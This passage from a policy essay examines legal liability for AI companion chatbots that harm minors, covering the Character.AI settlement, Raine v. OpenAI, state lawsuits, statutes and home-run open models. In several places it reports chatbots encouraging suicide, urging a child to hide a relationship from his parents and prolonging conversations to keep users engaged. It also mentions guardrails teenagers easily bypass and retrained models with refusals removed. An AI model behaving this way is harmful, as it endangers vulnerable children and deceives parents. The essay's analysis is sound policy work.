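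Goldman worries that this reasoning could make any developer strictly liable for every app built on its model. Developers might then stop licensing their models and offer only their own chatbots, leaving even fewer companies in the market. But the allegations against Google went well beyond licensing. They included claims that the model was first built at Google and that Google supplied cloud services suited to the app's needs. A developer that sells the same access to thousands of customers has done much less to create any one app.

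There is still good reason to hold some suppliers liable, because the eight-person company in the example might have no money to compensate the boy's family. A developer's liability could depend on how much control it had, for example whether it helped design the app or kept serving a customer after learning that the customer let children into sexual role-play.

The parties told the court on January 7, 2026 that they had settled, so no jury considered these questions. ABC 17 News reports that the agreement covered Google, Character.AI and its two founders, and that the defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The terms were not immediately available. The judge dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the lawsuit, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).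 Nothing suggests that they reopened it.

Other courts don't have to follow Conway's ruling, and companies still dispute it. In October 2026 OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three lawsuits over a mass shooting at Florida State University. The company argued that ChatGPT can't be considered a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

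### Raine v. OpenAI

In the answer it filed in November 2025, OpenAI put part of the responsibility on Adam Raine. The company said he had broken its terms of use, which required users under 18 to have a parent's permission and prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. The terms also required users not to rely on ChatGPT's output as their only source of information.

This kind of argument has some force against an adult who lies repeatedly to get dangerous information, because no company can see through every lie. It is much weaker against a 16-year-old. Under American law, minors can generally cancel their contracts, partly because they aren't expected to weigh the terms. If OpenAI's systems had recorded Adam's age and flagged his messages, as the family says, the company was in a far better position to enforce its rules than his parents were.

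California juries can hold both the company and the user responsible by assigning each party a percentage of the fault. If a jury set damages at $10 million and found the user 20% at fault, the company would owe $8 million. Juries usually judge a child's conduct against what a reasonable child of the same age would do, so a teenager's share should normally be smaller than an adult's.

In February 2026 a judge in San Francisco agreed to coordinate *Raine* with 11 other cases and paused them all until a trial judge was assigned, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Four more families and individuals sued on October 14, and their lawyers expect those cases to join the same proceeding. As of early December, there is no report of a trial or of a ruling on the terms-of-use argument.

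Most of the consolidated ChatGPT product liability cases concern adults. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes a summary of eight of them. Five of the eight involve a death, and the people who died were 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. Protections that apply only to minors would not have covered the three adults.

### Florida and eight other states

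Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026. The complaint has ten counts, including deceptive practices, negligence and strict liability, and the state is seeking penalties of up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026). The case moved to federal court, but a federal judge sent it back to state court in September (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026).

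On September 28, Florida asked the court for a temporary order while the case continues. Stan (2026) reports in *Stop calling it safe* that the order would keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT and stop the chatbot from prolonging conversations to keep users engaged. It also targets ChatGPT's use of first-person language. The court does not appear to have ruled on the request by early December. A ban would mean parents no longer had to supervise their children's use of ChatGPT, but teenagers would lose its help with homework.

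Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI separately on October 14. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the eight states share lawyers and that their complaints have long passages in common. They mainly claim that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. The states also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent. The cases are at an early stage, and no ruling has been reported.

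The states' approach avoids the hardest question in *Raine*, which is whether the chatbot helped cause the death. Unlike a family suing over a death, a state suing over deceptive marketing generally has to show only that the company misled consumers. States can also use existing laws, as the privacy group EPIC stresses in its comment that "No law has an AI exemption". Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska sued before their own chatbot laws had taken effect.

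This approach also makes weak protections risky for the companies that advertise them. Bernard and Hendrix note that the complaints cite both guardrails that are easy to get around and the age ratings OpenAI claimed for its app. If a company tells parents that its controls keep teenagers safe, but a teenager can get past them in five minutes, the controls could become evidence of deception.

### How statutes divide responsibility

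American chatbot laws put most duties on operators, fewer on app stores, and almost none on developers that only license their models.

| Party | What the law requires | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The duties on age, disclosure, design and crises in state chatbot laws | New York: penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. California: harmed children can sue |
| Operating system or app store | California: pass an age signal to apps. China: stores must check that companion apps have made the required filings | California: the attorney general can seek penalties. China: regulators can act against the store |
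| Developer that only licenses its model | Little under American chatbot laws. EU: give technical information to companies that build on the model | EU: regulators can impose fines |
| Parents and users | Nothing | They live with the consequences |

The most an operator could owe in New York is hard to calculate because the penalty applies per violation, and a court might count each child, each conversation or each forbidden feature as one. If it counted children, an operator that offered forbidden features to 2,000 of them could owe up to $50 million. That is far more than enough to close the eight-person company. A company the size of OpenAI could pay it, and might be more worried about a court order to change its product.

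A state attorney general can act before anyone is seriously hurt and ask a court to change the product for everyone, though the office has limited staff and may ignore a small app. A family can sue a company that no official has noticed, but only after someone has been harmed. California's SB 243 makes such lawsuits more affordable by letting an injured person recover legal fees and at least $1,000 per violation, even if their measurable losses are smaller. Adam's Law also gives harmed children a right to sue.

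California requires very little of app stores. As passed in 2025, its Digital Age Assurance Act protected stores and operating-system providers that complied in good faith from liability for a wrong age signal, or for what an app did with a correct one. This protection is fair when a birth date is wrong, because the store couldn't have known. But it also gives the store no reason to check whether a romance app it lists ignores the signal.

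China uses app stores as a checkpoint. This helps most when the operator is a small foreign company that regulators can't easily reach, because the store has an office in the country and business there to lose. But checking filings only confirms that the paperwork exists. It would be more useful for stores to run a short test before listing a companion app, such as opening an account with a 13-year-old's age signal and calling the app's crisis number. However, a store afraid of penalties might also reject lawful apps, leaving their makers with few other ways to reach phone users.

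Adam's Law requires operators to take reasonable measures against romantic replies to children, but an operator that uses another company's model may be unable to retrain it. It can write instructions, filter replies or switch suppliers, but to do any of these well, it needs to know how the model behaves with children. The EU requires developers of general-purpose models to tell operators what the models can and can't do, with an exemption for many open-source models. American legislators could add a requirement that developers share the results of child-safety tests.

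### Do notices and limits shift the burden?

Critics of notices, time limits and parental controls say these measures make users and parents responsible for a danger that companies created. People have had the same argument about gambling for more than 20 years. In 2004 Alex Blaszczynski, Robert Ladouceur and Howard Shaffer proposed the "Reno model", under which the industry gives gamblers the information they need but the individual makes the final decision to gamble. Charles Livingstone and Angela Rintoul replied in *Moving on from responsible gambling* (2020) that this approach blames people for being harmed and draws attention away from the machines and the companies that profit from them.

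British betting companies ran a well-known campaign with the slogan "When the fun stops, stop". Philip Newall and colleagues tested the slogan in a randomised experiment published in 2022 and found no evidence that it reduced betting. The government had already changed the product itself in 2019, when it cut the maximum stake on betting-shop terminals from £100 to £2. This protected gamblers whether or not they read any messages.

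The critics' charge fits some chatbot protections well. When the eight states sued, OpenAI's spokesman pointed to parental controls, break reminders and protections in the model, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). A break reminder costs a company almost nothing and lets it say that it told the teenager to stop. Parental controls let the company ask why the parents didn't switch them on, although few parents have used similar controls on social media.

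Supporters of the Reno model reasonably reply that most people gamble, or talk to chatbots, without serious harm, and that information lets them decide for themselves without restricting everyone. Parents also know things about a child that no company should try to learn. If parents were relieved of all responsibility, companies would monitor intimate conversations more and make decisions about bedtimes and friendships that most families would rather make themselves.

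The charge is also much weaker against some interface measures than others. An optional parental control protects the child only if someone turns it on, and a break prompt works only if the child decides to stop. A default limit like the one in Adam's Law ends the chat even if the child and the parents do nothing, and the operator loses whatever it would have earned from a longer session. The burden of that limit falls mainly on the operator, and moves to the parents only if they decide to lift it, which some will do because their child nags them.

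Legislators could state that showing a notice or offering parental controls is no defence for a company that failed to fix a danger it knew about. Companies would still have a reason to offer both.

### Is it better to fix the model?

If a character tells a child to hide a relationship from his parents, the most direct remedy is to stop the character from saying that. This protects children who lied about their age and children whose parents have never heard of the app. The wellness app Flourish's results in the farewell tests suggest that operators can make companions that behave better.

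Some harms don't come from any particular reply. A polite chatbot can keep a 15-year-old boy awake until two in the morning because he enjoys talking to it. Often the model has no information that he has been chatting for five hours or has school the next day. It may also lack his age, and a romantic scene that is acceptable for an adult is not acceptable for him. The operator has to supply his age and act on how long and how late he is chatting.

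Changing the model can also hurt the people the change is meant to help. When Replika made its companions colder, many users grieved for them. By contrast, users can close a notice they dislike. A model's behaviour is less predictable than a timer's, and over millions of conversations even a very low failure rate leaves many children unprotected.

The remedy should therefore depend on where the harm comes from. An operator should change what the model says before it spends money on notices if the harm is sexual replies to children, encouragement of suicide or pleas to stay in the conversation. It needs interface measures to address lost sleep and access by children, because better replies could even make the product harder to put down.

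### Models that run at home

Almost every measure discussed so far depends on an operator. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers learned in training, so anyone can download them and run the model on their own computer. A fairly small model with 8 billion weights, compressed to 4 bits each, takes up about 4 gigabytes. Many home computers can run it offline with free software.

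A teenager who runs a chatbot model on his own computer can have it play a girlfriend he describes and chat with it all night. No company sees the chats, checks his age or tracks how long he spends on them. California's and New York's chatbot laws give him little protection because nobody is running a service they could regulate. A company that sells a ready-made romance program with the model included might well count as an operator under California's definition, but a developer that only publishes weights probably wouldn't. No court appears to have decided either question.

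The three principles give less guidance here. Nobody earns more when the boy stays up late, and only people in his home can see that he does. Before publishing the model, the developer could have cheaply trained it to refuse sexual role-play with anyone who says they are a child and to suggest help when someone mentions suicide. Unlike a daily cap on a company's website, that training comes with the download. But other people can retrain the model to remove its refusals, and they have published many such versions. The developer can't recall copies that are already on people's computers.

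Websites that host these models could put the versions built for sexual role-play behind an age check. Parents can set up a computer's parental controls to limit how long any program runs. A determined 16-year-old can easily get round both, especially one who knows more about computers than their parents.

Nobody knows how many teenagers run models at home, because no company keeps the records. The number is probably small compared with the number who use phone apps, since running a model takes some skill and a decent computer. That rules for operators don't cover home use is therefore a poor reason to abandon them, but bans call for care because they give the most attached teenagers the strongest motive to learn to run a model themselves. Adults also benefit from running a model at home, because their chats stay private and no company can change or withdraw a companion they value.

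The gap matters most in a crisis. If a boy tells a model running on his own computer that he doesn't want to be alive, no detector flags the message and no staff review it. Unless someone at home notices, he depends on whatever advice about getting help the developer trained the model to give, and someone may have since removed that training.
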